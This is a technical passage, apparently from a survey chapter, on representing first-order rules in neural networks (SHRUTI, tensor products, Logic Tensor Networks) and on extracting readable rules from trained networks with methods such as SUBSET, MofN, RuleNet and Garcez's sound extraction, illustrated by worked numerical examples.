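The right-hand side depends only on how far the point (x, y) is from (70, 30). A hidden unit in a radial-basis network likewise responds less strongly to inputs farther from its centre. Each rule therefore corresponds to one hidden unit, and the rule's conclusion, here 0.8, is the weight from that unit to the output.

Jang and Sun (1993) showed that the two systems compute the same function under these conditions:

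- There are as many hidden units as rules.
- The antecedents use Gaussian curves, with the same width within each rule.
- "And" means multiplication.
- Each rule's conclusion is a constant.
- Both systems combine their results in the same way, either as a weighted sum or as a weighted average.

Training can move the centres and change the widths without breaking this equivalence, as long as each unit keeps a single width for all its inputs. The rules can still become hard to read. If two centres end up at temperatures of 70 and 71, the system has separate rules for "about 70" and "about 71", and their conclusions may differ widely even though they apply to almost the same cases.

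## Representing variables, objects and relations

The rules so far have been about fixed propositions, such as "there is smoke". Many useful rules apply to any objects that stand in the right relations:

if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z.

In the rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z", x, y and z are variables. The logic that handles variables, objects and relations is called first-order logic. A network with one unit per proposition can represent instances of this rule, such as "if Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cal, then Ann is a grandparent of Cal", but not the rule itself.

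With a fixed set of objects, one can write out every instance of the rule. For 100 people, each of the three variables has 100 possible values, so there are 1,000,000 instances. Each of the two relations can hold between 100 × 100 ordered pairs, which gives 20,000 atoms. The 1994 construction, in the version by Hitzler and colleagues, uses one hidden unit per rule instance and one input unit and one output unit per atom. It therefore needs 1,000,000 hidden units, 20,000 input units and 20,000 output units. Adding one person requires 30,301 more hidden units.

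The network's size is one problem. Another is that the million hidden units each learn separately unless they are forced to share weights. Without shared weights, training on Ann's family would correct only the instances about Ann's family.

### The binding problem

A design that needs fewer units has one for each object and one for each relation. To represent "John loves Mary", the network activates the units for John, loves and Mary. But "Mary loves John" activates the same three units. The binding problem is how a network can record which object fills which place in a relation.

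Separate units for "John as lover" and "Mary as loved" solve this for one fact at a time. With two facts, the ambiguity returns, because "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Susan" together activate the same units as "John loves Susan" and "Tom loves Mary". Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, call such unintended combinations ghost facts. A unit for every complete fact would rule them out, but that design needed a million hidden units for one rule.

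### SHRUTI: binding by timing

Shastri and Ajjanagadde's answer was to use time. Their model, which the 1993 article of the same title calls SHRUTI, has units that fire in short pulses, repeating in a regular cycle. Each object currently in use fires in its own time slot within the cycle. Each relation has a unit for every place in it, and that unit fires in the same slot as the object that fills the place. "John gave Mary the book" looks like this:

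| Time slot | Units that fire |
|---|---|
| 1 | John, giver |
| 2 | Mary, recipient |
| 3 | book, gift |

A rule is a set of connections between places. For "if x gives y z, then y owns z", one connection runs from "recipient" to "owner" and another from "gift" to "possession". One cycle later, "owner" fires in slot 2, in step with Mary, and "possession" fires in slot 3, in step with the book. If "owner" and "possession" are connected to the two places of "can sell", then after another cycle the network represents that Mary can sell the book.

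The same few connections work for any giver, recipient and gift, so the number of units grows only in proportion to the number of rules, stored facts, places and objects. The time to reach a conclusion depends on the length of the chain of rules, not on how many other rules the network contains.

The number of pulses that fit into a cycle limits the number of objects. Shastri and Ajjanagadde considered a 10-millisecond cycle and a 1-millisecond pulse biologically plausible, which allows at most ten pulses per cycle. Allowing for noise, they put the practical limit at about seven objects. Many facts can be active at once, as long as they involve the same few objects.

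Small differences in the delays along connections limit the depth of reasoning. Suppose each connection can shift a pulse by up to 0.05 milliseconds. With seven objects, the gaps between pulses are about 0.4 milliseconds, so neighbouring pulses can start to overlap once each has drifted by 0.2 milliseconds, which takes four steps. With five objects, the gaps are 1 millisecond and the limit is ten steps. These are worst cases, because they assume that neighbouring pulses always drift towards each other.

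The grandparent rule needs two facts about "parent" at the same time, but SHRUTI's basic design has only one set of units for each relation. Shastri and Ajjanagadde proposed adding a few duplicate sets, on the assumption that people rarely need more than three to five facts about one relation at once.

The version of the network that reasons backwards from a question has a further difficulty. If the question is whether Ann is a grandparent of Cal, no object has yet been assigned to y, so no time slot marks it, and the network can't check that Ann's child and Cal's parent are the same person. Shastri and Ajjanagadde therefore excluded rules in which a variable occurs more than once among the antecedents but not in the consequent. A version that reasons forwards from facts can make the check, using an extra unit that responds only when two places fire together. *Addressing Knowledge-Representation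 Issues in Connectionist Symbolic Rule Encoding for General Inference* (2000) describes a later design with further mechanisms for checking that groups of arguments match.

Rules are easy to read back from SHRUTI because each one is a visible pattern of connections between labelled units, but someone has to encode them first. The 1990 report leaves open how a network would learn such connections, and *Connectionist Model Generation* (Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, 2007) describes SHRUTI's learning capabilities as very limited. Extraction therefore mostly returns the rules that someone encoded.

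### Tensor products: binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, from 1990, bind an object to its place in a fact by multiplying the object's vector f, called a filler, by the place's vector r, called a role. The product is a matrix, f rᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. The matrix for a whole fact is the sum of these products.

Here is an example in two dimensions:

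- John = (1, 2)
- Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8)
- loved = (0.8, −0.6)

For "John loves Mary", the product of John and "lover" has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). The product of Mary and "loved" has rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum is the matrix M with rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). "Mary loves John" gives a different matrix, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).

To find out who the lover is, multiply M by the role vector:

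M · lover = (3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2),

which is John. This step is called unbinding. It is exact here because the two roles have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is 0.

Now change "loved" to (1, 0), whose inner product with "lover" is 0.6. M then has rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), and unbinding the lover gives

(2.8, 2.6) = John + 0.6 × Mary.

The answer, (2.8, 2.6), now includes part of Mary's vector. It is closer in distance to Mary than to John, although its direction is still slightly closer to John's. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) reports that picking the known filler with the most similar direction was accurate enough in practice that this interference didn't matter.

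Unbinding with a different vector, taken from the inverse of the matrix of roles, can also remove the interference exactly if no role is a weighted sum of the others. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) describes this method for fillers. In the example, the vector is (0, 1.25), whose inner product is 1 with "lover" and 0 with "loved", so multiplying M by it gives (1, 2) again. But in a two-dimensional space, any third role would be a weighted sum of these two, so adding one would bring the interference back.

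Products can also apply a rule to all objects at once. Let P be the sum of x yᵀ over every pair in which x is a parent of y. Multiplying P by itself produces terms of the form

(x yᵀ)(y′ zᵀ) = (y · y′) x zᵀ.

If the vectors for people have length 1 and are orthogonal, y · y′ is 1 when y and y′ are the same person and 0 otherwise. P² therefore contains exactly the grandparent pairs, and no unit represents an individual instance of the rule. However, 100 orthogonal vectors need 100 dimensions. Using fewer dimensions saves space, but P² then also contains weak, false grandparent pairs. The calculation also multiplies activations by each other, which an ordinary unit doesn't do, though attention in a transformer matches tokens in a similar way.

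Nested structures take even more memory. In "Tom believes that John loves Mary", the inner fact fills a place in the outer one, and each extra level multiplies the size of the representation by the length of the vectors. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) gives the example of trees five levels deep with vectors of length 128, which need 128⁵, or about 34 billion, numbers. Other schemes compress every product back to 128 numbers, but with 1,000 bindings stored, the noise is almost three times as strong as the signal. The paper's own method keeps the memory at a fixed size by giving up exact unbinding. It can test whether a given filler is in a given place, but to find an unknown filler it has to try every candidate.

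Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary trained networks form them without being designed to. Their method, DISCOVER, starts from a hypothesis about the fillers and roles. It then fits vectors for them, plus one linear transformation, so that the resulting tensor products approximate the network's internal vectors as closely as possible. To test the fit, the researchers replace the network's internal vectors with these approximations and check whether its output stays the same.

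One of McCoy and colleagues' examples is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. An encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. They found that tensor products could replace the vectors of this and other small networks with little or no change in behaviour. They also found tensor-product structure in seven large language models, and studied one of these, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

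The interventions are stronger evidence than the close fit, because they show that the networks use this structure. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's role inside the network. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The fitted vectors also worked for combinations of filler and role that were absent from the fitting data.

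This recovers how a network stores who did what to whom, which is one part of extracting rules from it. It doesn't recover the rules the network applies to that information. In the list example, an equation replaces the encoder, but the decoder that reverses the list is still an unexplained network.

### Logic Tensor Networks: training formulas to be true

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, put the rules into the training objective. They represent each object as a vector of numbers and each relation as a function, usually a small neural network. The function for "parent" takes two people's vectors and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The order of the inputs binds each person to the role of parent or child. The connectives of a many-valued logic combine these degrees into a truth value for a whole formula, and gradient descent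 adjusts the vectors and functions to maximize that value.

Suppose the current degrees are 0.9 for "Ann is a parent of Bob", 0.8 for "Bob is a parent of Cal" and 0.4 for "Ann is a grandparent of Cal". With the Łukasiewicz connectives, the two antecedents together have the value 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and the rule has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training can make this instance completely true by raising the grandparent degree to 0.7. It can also do so by lowering either parent degree by 0.3, which makes that parent relation less true.

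d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this kind of method soft encoding and contrast it with networks such as CILP, whose designers set the weights directly. A soft encoding keeps enforcing the rules throughout training and can find a compromise when they conflict with the data. But the trained network often doesn't encode the rules exactly. It may also take a reasoning shortcut, which means satisfying the rules through an interpretation that nobody intended. Denying parenthood would be one.

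The same functions serve all million instances of the grandparent rule, and a new person needs only one new vector. To score "for all x, y and z", one can average the truth of all the instances, or of a random sample of them. This average can be misleading. If nobody has more than two parents, 100 people have at most 400 chains from grandparent to parent to child. In every other instance at least one antecedent is false, so the rule is automatically true. A network that identified every parent correctly but no grandparents would still score at least 0.9996.

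After training, one can calculate the truth of any formula, including ones not used in training. This tests a candidate rule, preferably only on instances where the rule's antecedent is true. It doesn't find rules, because no unit or weight represents one, and somebody has to propose each candidate.

### Approximating programs with infinitely many atoms

With 100 people, writing out every instance is wasteful but possible. First-order programs can also describe infinitely many objects. Bader and colleagues use this one:

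- 0 is even
- x + 1 is even if x is odd
- x is odd if x is not even

There are two atoms for every whole number, so no finite network can have a unit for each atom. In 1999, Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr avoided this problem by encoding a whole interpretation as one number. Each atom has its own level, here 2n + 1 for "n is even" and 2n + 2 for "n is odd". The number is written in base 4, and its digit at position k is 1 if the atom at level k is true and 0 if it is false. The intended interpretation becomes 0.10011001…, or about 0.255 in decimal. Base 2 wouldn't work because 0.1000… and 0.0111… would be the same number, even though the two interpretations disagree about every atom.

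The immediate-consequence operator, which applies every rule once, now maps one number to another. Funahashi proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of numbers to any desired precision. It remains to show that the operator is continuous, meaning roughly that interpretations that agree on enough low-level atoms lead to results that also agree on the low levels.

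The 1999 theorem covers acyclic programs in which no two atoms share a level. For any n, some network matches one application of the rules on all atoms up to level n. Such a network can also approximate the program's unique fixed point from any starting state if its outputs are connected back to its inputs. In the example, n = 20 covers the numbers 0 to 9. The network may compute wrong truth values for atoms above level n, and no single network computes the correct values for all of them.

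The grandparent rule doesn't qualify if there are infinitely many people. "Ann is a grandparent of Cal" would need a higher level than "Ann is a parent of y" for every possible y, but only finitely many levels lie below any given one. Hitzler and colleagues later showed that acyclic programs of this kind are a small fraction of those whose operator a network can approximate. A network can approximate the operator if, in any interpretation, finitely many atoms determine whether the operator makes a given atom true. The grandparent rule fails this condition too, because although one chain is enough to show that Ann is a grandparent of Cal, showing that she isn't requires ruling out infinitely many people.

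Funahashi's theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists but does not give its weights or size, and Bader and colleagues call the 1999 result "purely theoretical". Their own construction takes the atoms up to level n, works out the result of applying the rules to every combination of their truth values, and gives each combination its own hidden unit. For the first 20 atoms of the even-and-odd program, it needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, hidden units. Only 20 instances of the rules have conclusions among those atoms, so writing these out and using the 1994 construction gives the same precision with 20 hidden units.

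Computer arithmetic adds another limit, since a standard 64-bit number holds only about 26 digits in base 4. Bader and colleagues therefore spread an interpretation over several numbers, for example one for the "even" atoms and one for the "odd" atoms.

Training can add and remove hidden units, so their network doesn't have to start at full size. They tested it only on the even-and-odd program. After training from scratch, it settled close to the intended interpretation within six steps from each of five random starting points. In another run, they deleted a third of the hidden units, and the error rose only slightly before further training repaired the damage. This shows that the method can work, but one three-rule program is little evidence that it would work on larger ones.

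In the network as constructed, the incoming weights of a hidden unit identify a combination of truth values, and its outgoing weights give the result. Reading off these weights gives a table of cases about particular numbers, but not the general rule "x is odd if x is not even". Bader and colleagues wrote in 2007 that extracting first-order rules would need "entirely new ideas". They suggested translating many candidate programs into networks and choosing the program whose network has weights closest to the trained ones. It was unclear how to measure closeness. Two networks with the same hidden units in a different order compute the same function, but their lists of weights can be far apart.

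## Reading rules from the weights of individual units

Propositional rules are easier to extract than rules with variables. If a unit's inputs are all 0 or 1, its weights and threshold determine a rule, and the task is to write that rule in a readable form. The early decompositional methods did this for one unit at a time. Towell and Shavlik (1993) set out the two assumptions behind their version in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*.

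### Two assumptions about trained units

The first assumption is that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, so that each connection carries either its full weight or nothing. Otherwise, a unit's output can differ from what its rule implies, as happened with KBANN's fading activations. For example, if "danger" and "occupied" are both at 0.7, the "evacuate" unit receives an input of 5.6 against a threshold of 6 and stays inactive, although both antecedents are closer to true than to false.

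One can check this assumption by running examples through the network and counting the activations that fall between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. If there are many, the extracted rules will often give different outputs from the network. A steeper sigmoid pushes activations towards 0 and 1, but it can also change the network's outputs.

The second assumption is that training has not changed what a labelled unit stands for. In a KBANN network, the hidden units take their names from the original rules, and the extracted rules reuse those names. If the "contact" unit now detects something else, its extracted rule may describe the unit perfectly and still mislead a reader. Measuring fidelity won't reveal this problem, because the rules give the same answers whatever the hidden units are called.

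One can compare a unit's activations with the truth of the original proposition, but a difference doesn't prove that the unit's meaning has changed, because training is supposed to correct the rules. The original promoter rules, for example, matched no promoters. Someone who knows the subject has to read the new rule and judge whether the old name still fits. A typical sign that it doesn't is a rule that makes no sense under its label. This is most likely when the original rules lacked a concept that the network needed.

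In their first paper on the method, Towell and Shavlik reported that trained KBANN networks satisfied both assumptions. Two years later they wrote that meanings were "usually" stable, and cited Richard Sutton's doubts that this holds in general. They recommended that an extraction program at least flag units whose meaning has shifted a lot.

### Justifying a single conclusion

Gallant's connectionist expert systems of 1988 met the first assumption by design, because each unit could only be 1 (true), −1 (false) or 0 (unknown). When a user asked why a system had reached a conclusion, the system produced an if-then rule, although it stored only a matrix of integer weights.

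Here is an alarm unit of this kind with a threshold of 1:

| Input | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| heat | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| test mode | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| gas | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The contributions add up to 8, so the alarm sounds. Gallant's routine takes the inputs that favoured this conclusion and adds them to a rule, starting with the largest weight, until those in the rule guarantee the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. Smoke contributes 4, but the other three inputs could contribute as little as −8, so smoke alone is not enough. Smoke and heat contribute 7, and the other two could contribute as little as −5. The total would then be 2, which exceeds the threshold, so the explanation is "alarm if smoke and heat".

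This rule holds in every case, even when gas and test mode are unknown. It is also quick to find, since the routine only sorts the weights and adds them up. But it gives just one sufficient reason. "Smoke and not test mode" would have been equally good here, and other cases need other rules.

### Searching for every sufficient combination

A complete description of a unit includes every combination of antecedents sufficient to activate it. Saito and Nakano (1988) and Fu (1991) searched for these combinations, an approach Towell and Shavlik call the subset method.

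In one of their examples, the inputs B, C and D have equal positive weights, and E has a negative weight of the same size. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1 and the threshold is 1.5. The search first tries single antecedents, then pairs, then larger sets. No pair is sufficient, because "B and C" fails when E is on and "B and not E" fails when C and D are off. Four sets of three are sufficient:

- B and C and D
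- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E

The search also finds "B and C and D and not E", but removes it because the shorter rules already cover it.

The sign of each weight reduces the number of possible rules to search, because an input with a positive weight can only be a positive antecedent and one with a negative weight can only be a negated antecedent. Each input is therefore either in the rule or not. With n inputs, this still leaves 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 inputs and about a billion for 30.

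Saito and Nakano limited their rules to four antecedents but still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Such a limit also fails whenever the true rule is longer. For one of the DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that even the smallest safe limit could require examining more than 100,000 sets.

They therefore limited the number of rules in their own version, SUBSET, instead of the number of antecedents. SUBSET first looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that exceed the threshold when all the negatively weighted inputs are off. For each set, it looks for the smallest groups of negative inputs that would switch the unit off, and adds the condition that none of these groups is fully on. In the example, {B, C} is sufficient unless E is on. The larger set {B, C, D} still matters because it is sufficient even with E on.

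TELL, the recent network whose structure converts directly into logic, uses a similar search. As AIhub explains, its extraction procedure sorts the weights in descending order and uses the network's monotonicity to avoid trying every combination. If a set of inputs is already sufficient, the procedure need not test larger sets that contain it. If adding the next-heaviest input to a set does not make it sufficient, adding a lighter one won't either.

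Such shortcuts save time, but a method that writes each minimal sufficient set as a separate rule still needs 252 rules for a single 5-of-10 unit.

### MofN: grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from SUBSET often followed a pattern. The four rules above, for example, are equivalent to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Their algorithm MofN looks for such rules directly, by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable:

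1. **Group the weights.** Put each of a unit's incoming connections in its own group, then keep merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average them.** Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. **Eliminate groups that don't matter.** First remove any group that can never change whether the weighted input exceeds the threshold. Then run the training examples through the network, setting one group's input to zero at a time, and remove any group that makes no difference in any example.
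4. **Adjust the thresholds.** Freeze the weights and retrain only the thresholds, using a steeper sigmoid so that the units behave more like step units.
5. **Write the rules.** Express each unit as a weighted count of true antecedents that must exceed a threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Replace the weights and threshold with M-of-N conditions, unless this would take more than five rules.

 The seven-input unit described earlier, which computes "2 of {A, C, F}", comes from Towell and Shavlik's illustration of these steps. Its exact threshold is 10.9. Three of its weights lie between 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four between 1.0 and 1.2. Steps 1 and 2 turn these into three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. Because the four small weights can never affect the output, step 3 removes them, and step 4 has nothing to correct. Step 5 gives

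Z if 6.1 × (number true among A, C, F) > 10.9,

which step 6 simplifies to "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}". In this case the averaging does no harm, because the original weights give the same rule.

A unit with two relevant groups can need several rules. Another of Towell and Shavlik's examples is

A if 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

There are three minimal ways to exceed 10:

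| True among B, C, D, E | True among X, Y, Z | Weighted input | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10.2 | A if 2 of {B, C, D, E} |
| 1 | 2 | 12.1 | A if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z} |
| 0 | 3 | 10.5 | A if X and Y and Z |

One from each group gives only 8.6. As plain conjunctions, the same three rules would take 19.

In the first row, the result can depend heavily on the first assumption, because two antecedents exceed the threshold by only 0.2. If B and C are hidden units with activations of 0.97, the weighted input is 9.9, and the unit is no longer clearly active even though the rule is satisfied.

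MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially. But MofN's faster method can introduce errors in step 3. If the small group in the seven-input unit could change the unit's output, but only for a combination of inputs that never occurs in the training examples, MofN would delete the group and the rules would be wrong for that combination.

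### Finding M-of-N rules without rounding

One can test exactly whether a step unit computes an M-of-N rule. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, first make every weight positive by negating inputs and adjusting the threshold. The unit then computes an M-of-N rule over all its inputs if the M smallest weights together reach the threshold and the M − 1 largest don't. In one of their examples, the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. The two smallest weights add up to 0.8 and the largest alone falls short, so the rule is "2 of 5". An earlier algorithm wrote the same rule as ten conjunctions.

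This test fails if the unit has any irrelevant inputs, as the seven-input unit does. The algorithm then checks the input with the largest weight. If that input is sufficient on its own, the rule begins "this input, or". If the unit can't be active without it, the rule begins "this input, and". Otherwise, the algorithm handles the cases with the input on and off separately. For the seven-input unit, this gives "(A and (C or F)) or (C and F)", which is correct but makes the simple "2 of 3" pattern hard to see. In the worst case, the formula grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

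Exact extraction also reproduces complications that the network doesn't need. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 5,644 mushrooms and extracted the rule that a mushroom is edible if its spore print isn't green and it smells of almond, anise or nothing. The rule was 99.7% accurate on those mushrooms. When they trained one network much further, until its mean squared error was below 0.001, the extracted rule had more than 20 conditions, which they suggest was due to overfitting. A rule from earlier work classifies all the mushrooms correctly with seven conditions, so most of the extra conditions were unnecessary for these data.

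### How accurate and readable the rules were

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN and SUBSET on the promoter and splice-junction problems, using 1,000 of the 3,190 splice-junction examples. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They compared the extracted rules with those of three symbolic programs. EITHER revises an existing rule set, C4.5 builds decision trees from examples alone and turns them into rules, and LINUS gives C4.5 the conclusions of the original rules as extra inputs.

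On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET and all three symbolic programs, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the network did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET was much worse. EITHER couldn't be tested on splice junctions because it doesn't handle rules with negation, and its promoter results came from its developer's thesis.

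SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network that had about 3,000 connections and was trained on all the examples. Five of the nine still contain weights and a threshold, because simplifying them would have taken too many rules. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky" but point out that biologists already use similar tables of weights.

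The rules contain information a biologist could use. Both MofN and SUBSET showed that the network had learned to ignore the original rules about conformation, which EITHER had independently dropped. The new rules allow some mismatches, whereas the original ones required every nucleotide to match. They also identify harmful substitutions. In one rule, a T at a certain position counts in favour of a promoter, while a C or G there prevents the rule from applying.

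Part of MofN's success may come from the choice of problems. A protein attaches to DNA when enough bonds form at several possible sites, which is naturally an M-of-N condition. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge this and call for tests on a wider range of problems. They also restrict the method to networks built from rules, since networks with random initial weights violate its assumptions.

### Why the rules miss the network's mistakes

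Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples and reported it separately for the examples that the network classified correctly and incorrectly:

| Problem | Method | All examples | Network correct | Network incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

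The figures in the last row can't all be exact, because the overall rate should lie between the other two, but the discrepancy is small. The large difference, between 99% and 10%, shows that the MofN rules for promoters almost always agree with the network when it is right but rarely when it is wrong.

Promoter recognition has only two possible answers, so the rules are right whenever they disagree with a wrong answer from the network. On the training examples, they disagree with nine in ten of the network's mistakes, so someone who reads the rules to find where the network fails will miss most of its failures.

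This problem barely affects overall fidelity because mistakes are rare. If a network is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000, rules that reproduce all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes have a fidelity of 99%. Anyone using extracted rules to look for errors should therefore measure fidelity on the errors separately, preferably on examples the network did not train on.

The procedure helps explain the pattern. Many mistakes seem to come from small weights that fit accidental features of the training data, and MofN averages or removes small weights. Step 4 then retrains the thresholds to reduce classification errors, which moves the rules towards the correct answers instead of the network's answers. Retraining towards the original network's outputs would be better for understanding that network.

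Other results support the idea that extraction removes overfitting. In earlier tests, the MofN rules were more accurate than the promoter networks they came from. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training method to reduce overfitting, the networks improved but the rules did not, and the rules' advantage disappeared.

They found the same effect on two of the MONK problems, whose true rules are known. They damaged the true rules in various ways, built networks from the damaged rules, and gradually enlarged the training set until the network and the extracted rules each classified all 432 cases correctly. In all but one of the conditions where the networks could learn the problem, the rules extracted by MofN needed fewer examples than the network. When the extracted rules first became perfect, the networks already classified their training examples correctly, but small weights still caused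 mistakes on other cases.

The second MONK problem, "exactly two of these six conditions hold", also suits the M-of-N form. Writing it out takes 15 conjunctions of six antecedents each, or a single rule that requires at least two of the six but not three or more. MofN found the correct rule whenever the network learned the problem. But in seven of the 15 damaged versions, the network couldn't learn its training data, and extraction then rarely recovered the rule.

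### RuleNet: extracting rules during training

MofN approximates the weights only after training is over. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) describes RuleNet, a network that moves its weights to the nearest readable rules several times during training and continues training from there.

RuleNet learns rules for changing strings of symbols. A typical rule is "if the first symbol belongs to category W and the third belongs to category Y, swap the first two symbols, replace the third with a, and copy the fourth". If a is in W and c is in Y, this rule changes "abcd" to "baad". The network must learn both the rules and the categories. One group of units assigns symbols to categories. Each rule also has its own condition unit, which detects whether the rule applies and controls a separate set of weights that carries out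 the rule's action.

McMillan and colleagues defined a template for each kind of rule, a pattern that the weights must follow. The templates for conditions use logic gates. For a conjunction of two categories, both weights equal some number φ, all other weights are 0, and the threshold is 1.5φ. For a disjunction, the threshold is 0.5φ.

Suppose training produces weights of 3.8 and 4.2 and a threshold of 6, with all other weights at 0. The closest conjunction has φ = 4, with weights of 4 and 4 and a threshold of 6. Its squared distance from the trained values is 0.08. The closest disjunction has φ = 4.9 and a squared distance of 14.3, so RuleNet would replace the trained values with the conjunction.

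RuleNet starts training with one rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the training data, it projects the weights onto the nearest templates and adds another rule, repeating this until the rules cover all the training examples. In one run with five rules to learn, it had two rules covering 24.5% of the examples after 8,000 passes, three covering 52% after 12,000, and all five rules after 20,000.

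McMillan and colleagues tested RuleNet on 14 training sets generated from two to eight rules. In almost every run where RuleNet found rules that covered the training set, they were exactly the rules that had generated the data, and in the remaining runs they were equivalent. On four of the sets, the researchers compared RuleNet with an ordinary network and with a similarly structured network without projection. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new examples, RuleNet was 100% correct, the ordinary network 7% to 35%, and the network without projection 7% to 27%.

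These results show how much the right templates can help, but the comparison favours RuleNet because the data came from the kind of rule that its templates describe. In a more realistic test, the network had to assign roles such as "instrument" to the nouns in 152 English sentences. RuleNet found six rules, including one that makes the subject the instrument if it belongs to a category of things that break other things, as in "The rock broke the window". The rules covered 97% of the training sentences and were correct for 84% of 1,307 new ones.

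After projection, the network's weights follow the rules' templates, so there is little doubt that the extracted conditions and actions describe the network faithfully. The categories are still learned functions, but one can list their members by presenting each symbol to the network. The method's main limitation is that someone has to know the form of the rules in advance.

### Extraction with a proof of soundness

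The 2001 method of Garcez and colleagues guarantees that every extracted rule holds in the network, unlike MofN and SUBSET as Towell and Shavlik used them. It uses an ordering of the possible inputs, so the result for one input can determine the results for many others.

The alarm unit from the comparison of accuracy and fidelity shows how such an ordering helps. Its weights are 2 for smoke, 1 for heat and 1 for gas, and its threshold is 1.5. Because all the weights are positive, switching on another sensor can never switch the alarm off. Four queries are enough to settle all eight cases:

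| Sensors on | Alarm | What else this settles |
|---|---|---|
| smoke | yes | every case that includes smoke |
| heat and gas | yes | nothing new |
| heat | no | the case with no sensors on |
| gas | no | nothing new |

The rules are therefore "alarm if smoke" and "alarm if heat and gas". They are sound and complete, and they include the unit's error of sounding the alarm for smoke alone. If an input has a negative weight, the ordering is reversed for that input, and the rule contains a "not".

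Garcez and colleagues use rules based on the ordering to prune the search, and other rules to simplify the result. They proved that the extraction is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. The method can then treat the network as a whole and only query its outputs, so this part is pedagogical.

In other networks, the same input may raise an output through one hidden unit and lower it through another, so a single ordering may not work for the whole network. Garcez and colleagues showed that such networks always contain regular subnetworks. Their method is decompositional because it extracts rules from each subnetwork and then combines them. The combined rules are still sound, but Garcez and colleagues state in an earlier report on the method that they had to give up completeness.

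If a sound rule predicts an alarm, the network sounds the alarm, so any mistake in the rule is also a mistake of the network. But if no rule applies, the network may still sound the alarm. Their experiments found very high fidelity, but an incomplete set of rules can still omit some of the network's errors.

Extracted rules can be incomplete when a method relies only on the minimum activation guaranteed for each hidden unit. Suppose an output unit has a threshold of 1.5 and two hidden inputs with weights of 1, and the rules for the hidden units guarantee only that each unit's activation is at least 0.7 when its antecedents hold. The guaranteed total is 1.4, so a sound method can't produce a rule for the output. For some inputs, though, both hidden units may reach 0.9, which brings the total to 1.8 and activates the output without any extracted rule to account for it.

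## Extracting rules from deep networks and from black boxes

MofN and similar methods describe one unit at a time and assume that each unit is nearly on or off. They are difficult to apply to deep networks, which have many layers and whose ReLU units can take any positive value. The alternatives are to learn rules from the network's outputs alone or to describe its layers one by one.

| | Querying the network | Opening it layer by layer |
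|---|---|---|
| Access | The network's answers to chosen inputs | The activations of the hidden layers, and for some methods the weights |
| Data | Real inputs, or artificial ones that resemble them | Real inputs to run through the network |
| Fidelity | One approximation, from inputs to answers | Often a chain of approximations, whose errors can add up |

Neither approach needs correct labels, because the network supplies the answers that the rules should match. But a chain of approximations needs high fidelity at every step. If the rules for each of five layers match that layer's output 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and never cancel out, the whole chain matches the network's output only 77% of the time.

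*Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) listed 14 extraction algorithms and found that only one, DeepRED, targeted deep networks. Querying seemed a promising way to extract rules from deep networks, because it doesn't depend on the number of hidden layers.

### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

A decision tree has a test at each internal node and a prediction at each leaf, so every path from root to leaf is an if-then rule. Ordinary tree-growing programs choose each test using the training examples that reach that node, and these soon become scarce. If each test splits the patients evenly in two, a tree that starts with 303 patients has fewer than 20 in each branch after four tests.

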